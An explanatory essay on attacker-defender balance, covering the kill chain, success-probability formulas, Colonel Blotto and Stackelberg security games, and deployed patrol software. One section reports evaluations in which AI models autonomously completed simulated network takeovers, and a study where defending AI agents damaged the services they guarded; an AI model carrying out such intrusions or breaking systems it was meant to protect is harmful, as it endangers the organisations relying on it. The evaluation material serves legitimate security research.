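The idea that an attack is a series of steps owes much to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper borrowed the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it covers everything from finding a target to assessing the damage, and divided a computer intrusion into seven stages. The intruder studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a lasting way back in, opens a channel for controlling the computer from outside, and only then steals or damages anything.

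Each stage depends on the ones before it, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and his colleagues concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, these intruders have no inherent advantage.

Their argument depends on the intruders trying again. It concerns well-funded spies who attack the same organizations for years and reuse their tools because building new ones for each attempt would cost too much. In their example, one group made three attempts in seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered that the group was using a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker cannot yet repair. In March, the group got past the earlier defenses by changing its file and its method of delivery, but it exploited the same flaw, which the defenders now knew about. By June, the defenders had countermeasures at the second through sixth stages.

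This example includes only attempts that the defenders noticed. An intruder who passed all seven stages unseen would not appear in it, so the example shows how defenders can learn from failed attacks but not how often attacks fail.

### Routes and steps in one formula

The IRA's claim and the intruder's dilemma fit into a single formula. Suppose that a route has n steps and that the attacker completes each one undetected with probability q. The whole route then succeeds with probability q^n. If the attacker can make m independent tries, and a failed try does not affect the next one:

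Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q^n)^m

An attack that needs more steps is less likely to succeed, but the attacker can offset this by trying more often. If an attack has eight steps and the attacker has an 80% chance (q = 0.8) of completing each one, a single try succeeds only 17% of the time. Ten tries give an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. That is disastrous for a defender with a weakest-link objective, who loses everything if any one route fails.

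If the first detection ends the campaign, however, the attacker's chance stays at 17% no matter how many other routes it has planned. A rogue whom everyone would hunt after one detected attempt is close to this position. Most attackers are somewhere in between, because a detection may or may not stop them from trying again:

| Chance that the attacker can try again after each detection | Chance of success within ten tries |
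|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 100% | 84% |

Whether an attack is worth trying therefore depends mainly on what the attacker loses if it fails. In the example, a try fails about five times for each time it succeeds, so it is worth making only if the attacker gains more than five times as much from a success as he loses from a failure. A criminal whose government protects him may lose an afternoon, while a spy agency may lose a zero-day that took months to find.

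The formula also shows how much a defender has to improve when an attacker can make more tries. To bring the chance of at least one success in ten tries back down to 17%, the defender has to cut each try's chance to 1.8%. It can do this by adding ten more steps of the same difficulty, or by raising its chance of detecting the attacker at each step from 20% to 39%. Offsetting a hundred tries would take about ten more steps again, as would each further tenfold increase, which favors defenders if extra steps are easy to add.

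### What the formula leaves out

Extra steps help the defender much less if the defenses share a weakness. Suppose a company's monitoring is equally likely to work everywhere, catching the attacker 40% of the time at each step, or to be broken everywhere and catch nothing. The average detection rate is still 20%, but the attacker now gets through all eight steps 51% of the time. Bejtlich acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that detection depends on how much the security team can see and that the team often doesn't control the computers it is supposed to watch.

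Defenders must also have time to act on an alarm. If alarms during the last three steps come too late, only those during the first five can stop the attack, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 17% to 33%. If alarms during the last six steps come too late, it rises to 64%. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco warns that AI could create this problem by letting attackers finish in minutes, before human analysts can respond. He works for Cisco, which sells security products, but these figures support his concern.

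Some attacks have only one step. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other people's private information directly from web servers. The servers had to be open to the public, so few other defenses were in the way.

The formula also assumes that every try is equally likely to succeed, but attackers look for the least protected route, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out. Suppose nine of ten routes have a 1.7% chance of success and one has a 66% chance. An attacker who picks a route at random has an 8% chance of success on a single try, while one who finds the weak route has a 66% chance.

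### Lohn's arguments for each side

Lohn thinks that a failed attack does the attacker little harm unless it reveals techniques or equipment needed for the next one. He also describes two kinds of attacker for whom one success may not be enough. An attacker with a deadline can lose if a few failures delay it until a crisis has passed, and an attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to break in again each time the defenders expel it.

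Lohn expects AI to allow more attacks in the same time, so defenders would have to make each one less likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins constant. But more attempts give defenders more chances to trace attacks and shut down the servers behind them. If AI speeds up everything except replacing those servers, replacing them could become the bottleneck.

The strongest argument for defense is probably that defenders control the environment being attacked. They decide which software to run, what to connect to the internet and which services are too risky to offer. Large companies do this well because they employ experts. If every organization had an AI system as good as those experts, small ones could catch up, and Lohn suggests that they might even become harder targets than large companies because they have a smaller attack surface.

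Defenders can also run the most capable AI systems they can afford on their own networks. An intruder's AI must either limit itself to the computing power of the machines it has broken into or exchange data with an outside system, and both can reveal the intrusion. Defenders lose this advantage when the attacker can work on its own computers, for example by searching publicly available code for flaws.

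Defenders also have an advantage in numbers, and they can share what they find. Suppose an attacker uses the same tool against ten companies, each with a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that none of them notices is only 35%. If the companies share their discoveries quickly, one detection can make the tool useless against all ten. Each additional target then adds a chance of failure, much as an additional step does in a single attack. Guido's attackers are especially exposed to this risk because they rely on a few methods that work widely.

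Apart from the attacker needing only one success, the strongest arguments that offense has the advantage concern the burdens on defenders. Defenders have to keep their systems running while they repair them, and a repair can itself cause an outage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. If AI speeds up both sides' technical work but defenders still have to wait for a manager's permission to act, attackers gain more.

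Defenders often use the same software, so one flaw can expose thousands of organizations at once. Lohn thinks AI could make this worse if a few systems wrote most of the world's code and kept repeating the same mistakes. But the makers of those systems could reduce the problem by instructing them to vary the code they write.

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and he lists 44 effects he expects AI to have. He is more hopeful about large, tedious jobs, such as reviewing old code and applying security standards, than about flaws that are hard to repair, such as those in hardware. He collected the arguments without judging their strength, so the fact that there are nine on each side does not show that the sides are evenly matched. He describes his own assessments as preliminary.

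### Tests of AI agents

In 2025, Lohn considered AI too unreliable to work without close supervision on most security tasks. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, suggest that this changed quickly for attackers. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploration to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

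AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* listed 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network, which no model had completed before.

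Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. The improvement since earlier models is much clearer. AISI also found that models got further when allowed more computing, up to the highest limit it tried, so the results may understate what the models can do.

Nobody was defending these networks. AISI gave the models access to them at the start, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The tests therefore measured whether a model could complete each step, while q in the formula is the chance of completing it undetected. With a defender who had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would have fallen to about 12%. AISI similarly limited its conclusion from its April tests, saying that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly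 defended networks once it had access, and said it was building simulations with active defenders.

An earlier study did include defenders. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a platform for hacking contests. The two teams in a match received identical computers with deliberate flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

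The teams broke into their opponent's computer 28% of the time and repaired at least one flaw in their own 54% of the time, but this apparent advantage for defense disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. Many defending agents damaged the services they were supposed to protect, sometimes by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 24% repaired a flaw and kept everything running, and 15% also kept the opponent out for the whole match. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

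This result is weaker evidence for equality than it sounds. With only 46 teams, the study could not have detected a moderate advantage for either side. The difference between 28% and 24% is consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The two rates also measure different things. A defending agent could succeed because its opponent never found a way in, and an agent that repaired one flaw could still lose because the computer had others. In fact, 4 of the 11 teams that made a repair and kept their services running were still broken into.

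Fewer attacking agents succeeded at each step. Of the 46, 13 broke in, 6 captured a file that proved they had user-level access, and 1 gained full control of the computer. Balassone and his colleagues attribute part of this decline to the time limit.

They list other limits, including that they used only one model and only Linux computers, and that people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the study ends by recommending that software to defenders. The attackers also had little to lose, because a failed attempt used up only part of their 15 minutes.

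## Spreading resources over many targets: Colonel Blotto and weakest-link games

The formula for routes and steps treats the chance of stopping an attacker at each point as fixed. In practice, defenders can raise it at one point by taking guards or money from another. Attackers also have limited forces and must decide where to send them. Game theorists have studied this problem for a century as the Colonel Blotto game.

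In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets of force over several battlefields without seeing each other's choice. Whoever sends more force to a battlefield wins it, and each player wants to win as many as possible.

Suppose two players each divide 12 battalions among three battlefields. A player who sends 4 to each loses two battlefields to an opponent who sends 6, 6 and 0, but 6, 6 and 0 loses two to 0, 7 and 5. A player who can predict the opponent's division can always win two battlefields by leaving empty the one where the opponent is strongest and sending slightly more than the opponent to the other two. Both players therefore need a mixed strategy, which picks among divisions at random.

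In equilibrium, each player sends between 0 and 8 battalions to each of the three battlefields, with every amount equally likely and the total always 12. Each battalion the opponent sends to a battlefield, up to 8, then raises its chance of winning there by one eighth. However the opponent divides its 12 battalions, it wins at most 12/8 = 1.5 of the three battlefields on average.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 solved the case of equal budgets and three equal battlefields. In 1950, Gross and Wagner solved the case of unequal budgets and two battlefields in a memorandum for the US Air Force, which also introduced the colonel's name. It took until 2006 for the economist Brian Roberson to solve the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields. The game is difficult to solve because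 the random amounts a player assigns to the battlefields must add up to the budget every time.

### Budgets that hold on average

A variant called General Lotto avoids this difficulty by requiring each budget to hold only on average. A police force with a yearly overtime budget is in roughly this position, since it can put many extra officers on the street one week and none the next. If a player has budget X and the opponent has Y, the player's share of the battlefields in equilibrium is:

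Share = X/(2Y) if X is less than Y

Share = 1 − Y/(2X) if X is at least Y

A player with half the opponent's budget wins 25% of the battlefields. It contests only half of them, so that it can match the opponent's average force there, and it wins half of those it contests. The number of battlefields does not affect the result.

Paarporn and Marden report that General Lotto approximates Colonel Blotto well when there are about ten or more battlefields. The two games still differ when one side is much richer. With fixed budgets, a player with ten times the opponent's budget can match that entire budget on each of ten battlefields and lose none. In General Lotto, the poorer player still wins 5% of the battlefields on average, because it sometimes spends far more than its average.

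### When one loss is enough

Neither version yet describes a defender with a weakest-link objective, who must hold every point, against an attacker with a best-shot objective, who needs only one. Paarporn and Marden give the solution when budgets hold on average. If the defender has budget X, the attacker has Y and there are n points, the defender's chance of holding all of them is:

Chance = X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

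Chance = 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

This is the General Lotto formula with nY in place of Y, so the defender does as well as it would in an ordinary General Lotto game against an opponent with resources nY.

To see why, suppose the defender's budget X is at least nY. The defender draws one amount uniformly at random between 0 and 2X/n and puts it on every point, which uses X on average. An attacker who puts a force of y (up to 2X/n) on one point breaks in with probability y ÷ (2X/n), or ny/(2X). Attacking a second point with a smaller force adds nothing, because every point has the same defense. An attacker who uses Y on average therefore breaks in with probability at most nY/(2X).

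The attacker can also guarantee itself that much by attacking with probability nY/X, picking one point at random, and sending a random force between 0 and 2X/n. The defender then faces the same risk at every point, so it gains nothing by moving forces from one to another.

A defender with less than nY does not have enough to do this all the time. In equilibrium, it covers every point with the same random amount, between 0 and 2Y, a fraction X/(nY) of the time, and leaves every point open the rest of the time. The attacker always attacks one random point, and succeeds half the time if the points are covered and every time if they are open.

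A defender who sometimes leaves points open does better to leave them all open at once than to choose separately for each. Suppose a defender with a budget of 5 left each of ten points open half the time, independently of the others. An attacker who sent a tiny force to all ten would find at least one open 99.9% of the time.

The table shows both strategies for ten points and an attacker with a budget of 1.

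| Defender's budget | How often the defender covers the points | Cover at each point | How often the attacker strikes | Defender's chance of holding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 to 2 | Always | 25% |
| 10 | Always | 0 to 2 | Always | 50% |
| 50 | Always | 0 to 10 | 20% | 90% |

In ordinary General Lotto, a defender with a budget of 5 would win 90% of the points. It has only a 25% chance of winning all of them, and it would need a budget of 500 to raise that chance to 99%.

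The formula also applies to the earlier example of ten sites, each with an offense-defense balance of 3:1. If both sides spend the same amount, then X = 3 and Y = 1, and the defender holds all ten sites 15% of the time.

### Hard limits and partial losses

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker can save up resources. If the attacker could never send a force larger than 1, a defender with a budget of 10 could put 1 on each of the ten points and always hold them all, since ties go to the defender in these models. The table gives this defender a 50% chance because the attacker sometimes sends nearly 2. The average-budget version suits a group that can save money for one large bomb, but it exaggerates the danger from an attacker with a fixed capacity.

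The models also assume that neither side sees the other's choice. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, think this is reasonable when attackers must act before they know where the defenders are, or when defenders can hide their forces or move them quickly at random. An attacker who could see each day's defenses would strike when they were thin, and would break in about 45% of the time, instead of 10%, against the random plan of the defender with a budget of 50. Researchers use a different family of models, called security games, for this problem.

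The factor of n disappears if the defender can lose one point without losing everything. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) considers a defender who keeps a link in a network if it holds the points at both ends. The paper solves the game for networks whose points fall into two groups, with links only between the groups, such as chains, stars and trees. However many points the network has, the defender keeps the share of links it would win if each link were a single target and the attacker had twice the budget. Against an attacker with a budget of 1, a defender with 5 keeps 80% of the links, and one with 50 keeps 98%. On other networks, the defender can do at least as well.

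These percentages measure how much survives, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table, which measure how often everything survives. How much survives matters to a defender who can work around damage, such as a power company that can reroute electricity.

Points also differ in value. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, study an attacker who can strike only one point at a time and a defender who loses only what that point is worth. In their example, three points account for half, a third and a sixth of the total value. With equal budgets, the defender keeps 70% of the value, compared with 50% if the attacker can spread its forces. When the attacker has twice the defender's budget, the defender keeps 62.5% instead of 25%. In the weakest-link game, the same restriction would not hurt the attacker, because it already does best by striking one point.

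Their calculations also suggest that when the attacker has a tenth of the defender's budget, the defender covers the points in proportion to their value, and the attacker does best by striking the least valuable point 55% of the time. A richer attacker concentrates on the most valuable point.

### Shared and redundant defenses

The weakest-link game assumes that a unit of defense protects only one point. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving the defender several kinds of resources, some of which work against more than one kind of attack. The attacker has a separate budget for each kind of attack and needs only one success of any kind.

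Suppose a company has 2 units of software that stops only malware and 4 units of analysts' time. The attacker has 3 units for malware and 1 for phishing, meaning forged messages that trick employees. For each kind of attack, divide the attacker's budget by the defender's average force against it, and add up the results to get α. The defender's chance of stopping everything is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) otherwise. If the analysts can work only on phishing:

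α = 3/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, so the chance is 1/3.5, or 29%

Now suppose the analysts can also work on malware, at 80% of their effectiveness against phishing. The best plan moves about 45% of their time to malware:

α = 3/(2 + 0.8 × 1.79) + 1/2.21 = 1.33, so the chance is 1/2.66, or 38%

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that this solution is exact for two kinds of attack. For more than two, they prove only upper and lower limits on the defender's chance, but the limits were practically identical in a test with five kinds.

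The gain is modest because the model lets defenders move shared resources around but doesn't let one unit protect several points at once. An analyst working on malware, for example, is not working on phishing. If every unit protected all the points at full strength, the number of points would no longer affect the result, and a defender with a budget of 10 against an attacker with 1 would have a 95% chance of winning instead of 50%. A software update that repairs the same flaw on every computer comes close to this, as long as the update works.

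Redundancy also helps the defender. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) drop the budgets and let each side buy as much force as it finds worthwhile. The outcome then depends on how much each side values winning relative to what it pays for force. They divide the targets into groups and assume that the defender loses if any one group fails. Some groups fail if any of their targets falls, while redundant groups fail only if all of their targets fall. A group of the first kind with n targets adds n to what can be called the system's exposure, while a redundant group of n targets adds only 1/n.

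One of their examples is a system of 16 points, with three groups of two essential points and two redundant groups of five. Its exposure is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1/5 = 6.4. If all 16 points were essential, the exposure would be 16. The defender's relative strength, R, is the ratio of the defender's stake to the attacker's, divided by the exposure. The defender's chance of keeping the system running is R/2 if R is below 1, and 1 − 1/(2R) otherwise. A defender with 32 times as much at stake as the attacker has a 90% chance in this system, and would have a 75% chance if all 16 points were essential.

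Within a redundant group, the tactics reverse. The attacker must win at all five points, so the defender protects one chosen at random and leaves the other four open.

Much of the defender's success in this model comes from the attacker choosing not to attack. When R is 5, the attacker makes no attack 80% of the time because an attack would take more resources than it is worth. But if the attacker values winning as much as the defender does, R falls to 1/6.4 and the defender's chance of success falls to about 8%, even with the redundant groups.

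### When the larger force can lose

In these games, the larger force at a point always wins. Derek Clark and Kai Konrad studied a version in 2007 that works like a lottery, in which a side with 3 units against 1 wins the point 75% of the time. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) shows that this version has only one equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks every point because the first units it sends to a new point raise its chances more than extra units sent to a point already under attack.

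The defender does somewhat worse under the lottery than when the larger force always wins. With ten essential points, a defender who has 5, 10 or 50 times as much at stake as the attacker holds all of them 19%, 39% or 82% of the time under the lottery. If the larger force always wins, the figures are 25%, 50% and 90%, the same as in the table of budgets.

An attacker's best strategies under the two rules are therefore opposite, and Kovenock and colleagues tested whether people follow them. They paired 96 Purdue University students at random in each round, one as attacker and one as defender. Both divided tokens over four targets, which the instructions called boxes. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Everyone lost the tokens they spent, win or lose. Half the students played under the rule that the larger number wins,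 and half under the lottery rule. Each student played 40 rounds, in both roles and with both prizes.

| Rule | Attacker's prize | Attackers who chose at most one target: predicted | Observed | Attacker's success rate: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number wins | 40 | 100% | 89% | 40% | 33% |
| Larger number wins | 80 | 100% | 81% | 69% | 68% |
| Lottery | 40 | 0% | 54% | 52% | 51% |
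| Lottery | 80 | 0% | 51% | 74% | 68% |

When the side that allocated more to a target won it, behavior came fairly close to the theory. Defenders with the smaller prize covered all four targets 87% of the time, against a predicted 100%. With the larger prize, they covered all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time, against predictions of 62.5% and 37.5%. The students apparently worked out that defending only some of the targets is pointless.

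Under the lottery rule, defenders again mostly covered every target, but attackers chose one target or none more than half the time, when in theory they should have attacked all four. This seems to have reduced their earnings. Leaving out players who spent wildly, Kovenock and colleagues estimate that with the smaller prize, attacks on a single target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7.

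Players also spent too much under the lottery rule, exceeding the prediction by 21% to 47% on average. Defenders facing the larger prize lost about 14 tokens a round under this rule, although they could have broken even by spending nothing.

Kovenock and colleagues think attackers chose a single target because one success was all they needed. If they are right, the theory's apparent success under the other rule is less convincing, because attacking a single target happens to be the right strategy there. Two of the three researchers had developed the theory, although their results count against part of it.

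They also suggest that quiet periods between terrorist attacks might come from strategy instead of a shortage of resources. When the larger number of tokens won and the prize was 40, attackers stayed out of 28% of rounds, compared with a predicted 20%. But these attackers received new tokens every round, so the experiment can't show how a group behaves when it must save up for its next attack.

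## Guarding against an attacker who watches first: security games

Neither player in a Colonel Blotto game sees the other's choice. But someone planning to attack an airport can sit in the terminal for a week and note when the patrols pass. Researchers study this problem with Stackelberg security games, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who analyzed markets where one firm moves first and its rival responds.

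The defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to placing them at random, with a fixed chance of covering each target. The attacker learns these chances by watching but can't know where the guards will be on a particular day. It then attacks the target where it expects to gain the most.

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 5 to the attacker, who gets nothing from attacking a guarded target. The attacker's expected gain from a target is its value times the chance that it is unguarded.

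| Time the guard spends at the richer target | Expected gain at the richer target | Expected gain at the poorer target | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Choosing which target to guard by coin toss is no better than always guarding the richer one. The best schedule makes the attacker indifferent between the two targets. If c is the chance of covering the richer target, this requires 10 × (1 − c) = 5 × c, so c = 2/3.

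When the defender randomizes, the attacker can still choose the target but can no longer choose one that it knows to be unguarded. This works only if the day's assignment stays secret. An attacker who could see each morning where the guard was would go to the other target and gain 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.67 on average, more than the 5 it would gain if the guard never left the richer target.

Guarding each target in proportion to its value is best in this example, but not in general. If there were a third target worth 1, following that rule would let the attacker gain 3.75 at the richest target. Leaving the third target unguarded would keep the gain at 3.33, because the attacker would still gain more by attacking either of the others.

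Attackers usually also lose something if caught, which makes a few guards more effective. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two guards and four targets. The last column of the table follows from its numbers.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if caught | Chance of a guard | Defender's expected loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
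| 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | 67% | 4.7 |

On this schedule, the attacker's expected gain is zero at every target. At target 4, for example, the attacker wins 10 a third of the time and loses 5 otherwise. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer any target, but the defender would much rather face an attack on target 1. The defender can make target 1 the attacker's best choice by guarding it very slightly less.

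### Why commitment can help

Letting an attacker study the schedule can help the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows why with a small abstract game. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower chooses C | Follower chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses A | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

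Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from A than from B. A follower who can't see the leader's choice therefore expects A and chooses C, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits openly to choosing B slightly more than half the time, the follower does better by choosing D, and the leader gets about 2.5.

A leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as it would without committing, because it can always announce the strategy it would have used anyway. But committing to a single action guarantees a loss in rock, paper, scissors, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*.

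In the example with one guard, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the best schedule is the same whether or not the attacker watches. Korzhyk and colleagues prove something similar for many security games where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, the best schedule against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't watch, so the defender doesn't need to know how much the attacker has seen. This often doesn't hold when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

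### Announcing defenses or hiding them

A defender can also decide how much the attacker sees. Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of damage at a stadium and 10 at a warehouse, and the attacker values the stadium four times as much as the warehouse. Guards have cut the chance of a successful attack on the stadium to 20%, while an attack on the warehouse would certainly succeed.

An attacker who doesn't know about the guards chooses the stadium and does 20 units of damage on average. One who does know expects a payoff of 4 × 20% = 0.8 from the stadium and 1 from the warehouse, and so chooses the warehouse and does 10 units of damage. Announcing the defense therefore halves the damage. But if the guards had cut the chance of success at the stadium to 5%, the expected damage would have been 5 with secrecy and 10 with an announcement. Diverting the attacker is useful only if an attack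 elsewhere does less damage on average than an attack on the guarded target that would probably fail.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, analyze a more general version in which the attacker sees the defenses but the defender can only estimate what the attacker values. They find that the defender prefers its choices to be public, because it can plan them with the attacker's reaction in mind, and that it may not want extra protection even when that protection is free. In the example, protecting the warehouse well enough to stop half of the attacks there would send the attacker back to the stadium and raise the expected damage from 10 to 20.

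Bier (2005), in an earlier report on the same model, describes cases where secrecy is probably better. Air marshals, the armed officers on some passenger flights, can't be split among planes, so a published list of the protected flights would direct attackers to the others. Heavy protection can also show an uninformed attacker which targets are valuable, and some hackers prefer well-defended computers for the challenge.

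Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who knows that one of its sites is weaker than it looks. More guards would reduce the expected damage from an attack there, but they could also reveal the weakness and make an attack more likely. When weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, Powell finds that the defender generally does best to allocate its resources as if it did not know about the weakness. If weak sites are easier to improve, protecting them may be worth the risk of exposing them.

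Bier also considers cases with too many targets to protect. Suppose terrorists will attack one of 1,000 equally attractive buildings and do $100 million of damage. Installing a measure that stops half of all attacks in every building would cost $80,000 per building, or $80 million in total, and prevent $50 million of damage on average. But an owner who installed it alone would avoid $100,000 of expected damage, because the terrorists would pick another building. Separate owners can therefore overspend on shifting the danger to each other. Bier concludes that a government should protect only the few targets most likely to attract an attack, and otherwise try to make attacking more costly.

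### Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his group at the University of Southern California had developed it. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), airport security experts supplied the payoffs, which the developers tied to the number of people an attack could kill.

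The police had previously run one checkpoint a day, which stayed in one place all day, and its location changed from day to day in a fixed, repeating order. With ARMOR they moved checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget let them run several at once. Jain and colleagues report that officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at these checkpoints by January 2009.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop ARMOR, collected the evidence that it worked. They calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams that chose terminals at random with equal chances, but only if attackers behaved as the model assumed. They also report experiments in which volunteers played a game where they tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's method did better than equal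 chances whether the volunteers knew a lot about the defenses or nothing. Equal chances are an easy standard to beat, however, because some terminals matter more than others.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 in which officers found firearms, and conclude that the checkpoints seemed to be catching potential attackers at a high rate. But a driver with a gun in the car may not have meant to attack the airport, and the list includes no month before ARMOR for comparison. Even if earlier figures showed fewer such stops, the larger number of checkpoints could explain the increase.

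Nobody can measure deterrence directly, because that would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrols. *AI for Social Impact* reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years after internal evaluations. This suggests that the program was practical and produced no obviously foolish schedules, but a police force with no attacks to count could be satisfied with a schedule that deterred nobody.

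### Marshals, boats and rangers

The Federal Air Marshal Service began using a related program, IRIS, on a limited scale in October 2009. There are about 17 trillion ways to put ten marshals on a hundred flights, so instead of listing them, the program calculates only each flight's chance of having a marshal, because the payoffs depend only on those chances. Marshals also have to get home, so the program assigns them to round trips. *Security Applications* (2009) acknowledges that researchers often can't run proper controlled experiments on systems like ARMOR and IRIS once they are in use, and that laboratory experiments leave out some of what matters.

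The US Coast Guard uses a program called PROTECT to plan patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) notes that it was one of the first deployed systems to assume that attackers make mistakes. In Boston, its developers found that earlier patrols had been heavier on some days of the week than on others, a pattern that disappeared with PROTECT. Removing the pattern was an improvement whether or not anyone had been watching, because an attacker could have exploited it.

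Programs that target common offenses are easier to test, because officers can count fare dodgers every day but may never meet a terrorist. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the largest field evaluation of security games was a set of trials on the Los Angeles Metro, where related software scheduled patrols against fare evasion, crime and terrorism.

Poaching also happens often enough to produce data. A program called PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares and suggests patrol routes for rangers. In field trials in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more snares in areas it had rated high-risk than in areas it had rated low-risk. These trials support the predictions but don't show that the patrols deterred poachers or that more animals survived. Rangers also find snares only where they walk, so the program has little training data on places they seldom visit.

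### What the defender has to know

The two-target schedule works only if the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker. If the poorer target is worth 9 but the guard thinks it is worth 5, the guard protects it only a third of the time, and the attacker gains 6 on average by attacking it. With the correct value, the guard could have held the attacker to 4.7.

Overlooking a target is worse. Suppose the defender has left a third target, worth 8, off the list. It gets no guard, so the attacker gains 8 however well the defender has scheduled the other two. If the defender had known about it, the best schedule would again have held the attacker to 4.7. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) includes spending on border defense, intelligence and counterterrorism, which can protect every site at once. Unlike the schedules, such spending may also stop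 attacks on targets that the defender never thought of.

Real attackers also don't calculate the way the basic model assumes. Sinha and colleagues describe a common alternative, in which the chance that an attacker picks a target is proportional to e^(w × c + a), where c is the chance that the target is guarded, a is how attractive it is, and w is a negative number that measures how strongly guards deter attackers. With w = −3 and two equally attractive targets, one guarded two-thirds of the time draws 27% of the attacks, and one guarded a third of the time draws 73%.

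Researchers estimate w and a from past attacks. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that in experiments, schedules based on such models protected targets better against both novices and security experts. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games*, added that attackers learn from their own successes and failures and may have seen only part of the attack surface. Estimating these effects takes data on many attacks by similar people, which rangers have but airport police don't.

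Relying on attackers' habits can also backfire. If 80% of attackers went for the richer of the two targets regardless of the guard's schedule, a guard who always stood there would cut the average loss to 1. But an attacker who noticed this would go to the other target and gain 5.

An attacker's attitude to risk also affects which target it chooses. Qian, Haskell and Tambe note in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that the standard model assumes attackers care only about the average result, but studies have found some terrorist groups to be averse to risk. In the four-target example, a cautious group would choose target 1, where it has the least to lose, which would suit the defender. A group that liked to gamble would choose target 4, where the defender's expected loss is nine times as large.

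### Language models as players

All these games give the attacker a fixed list of targets, but someone writing a deceptive email can choose among endless messages. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) argues that games with a limited set of messages and fixed payoffs can't represent this, and proposes having language models play both attacker and defender.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) applies the idea to spearphishing, in which the attacker tailors a forged message to one person. This reverses the order of play, because the attacker moves first by sending the message and the defender responds after reading it. Each side has private information and chooses a prompt to guide its language model's reasoning, instead of choosing targets.

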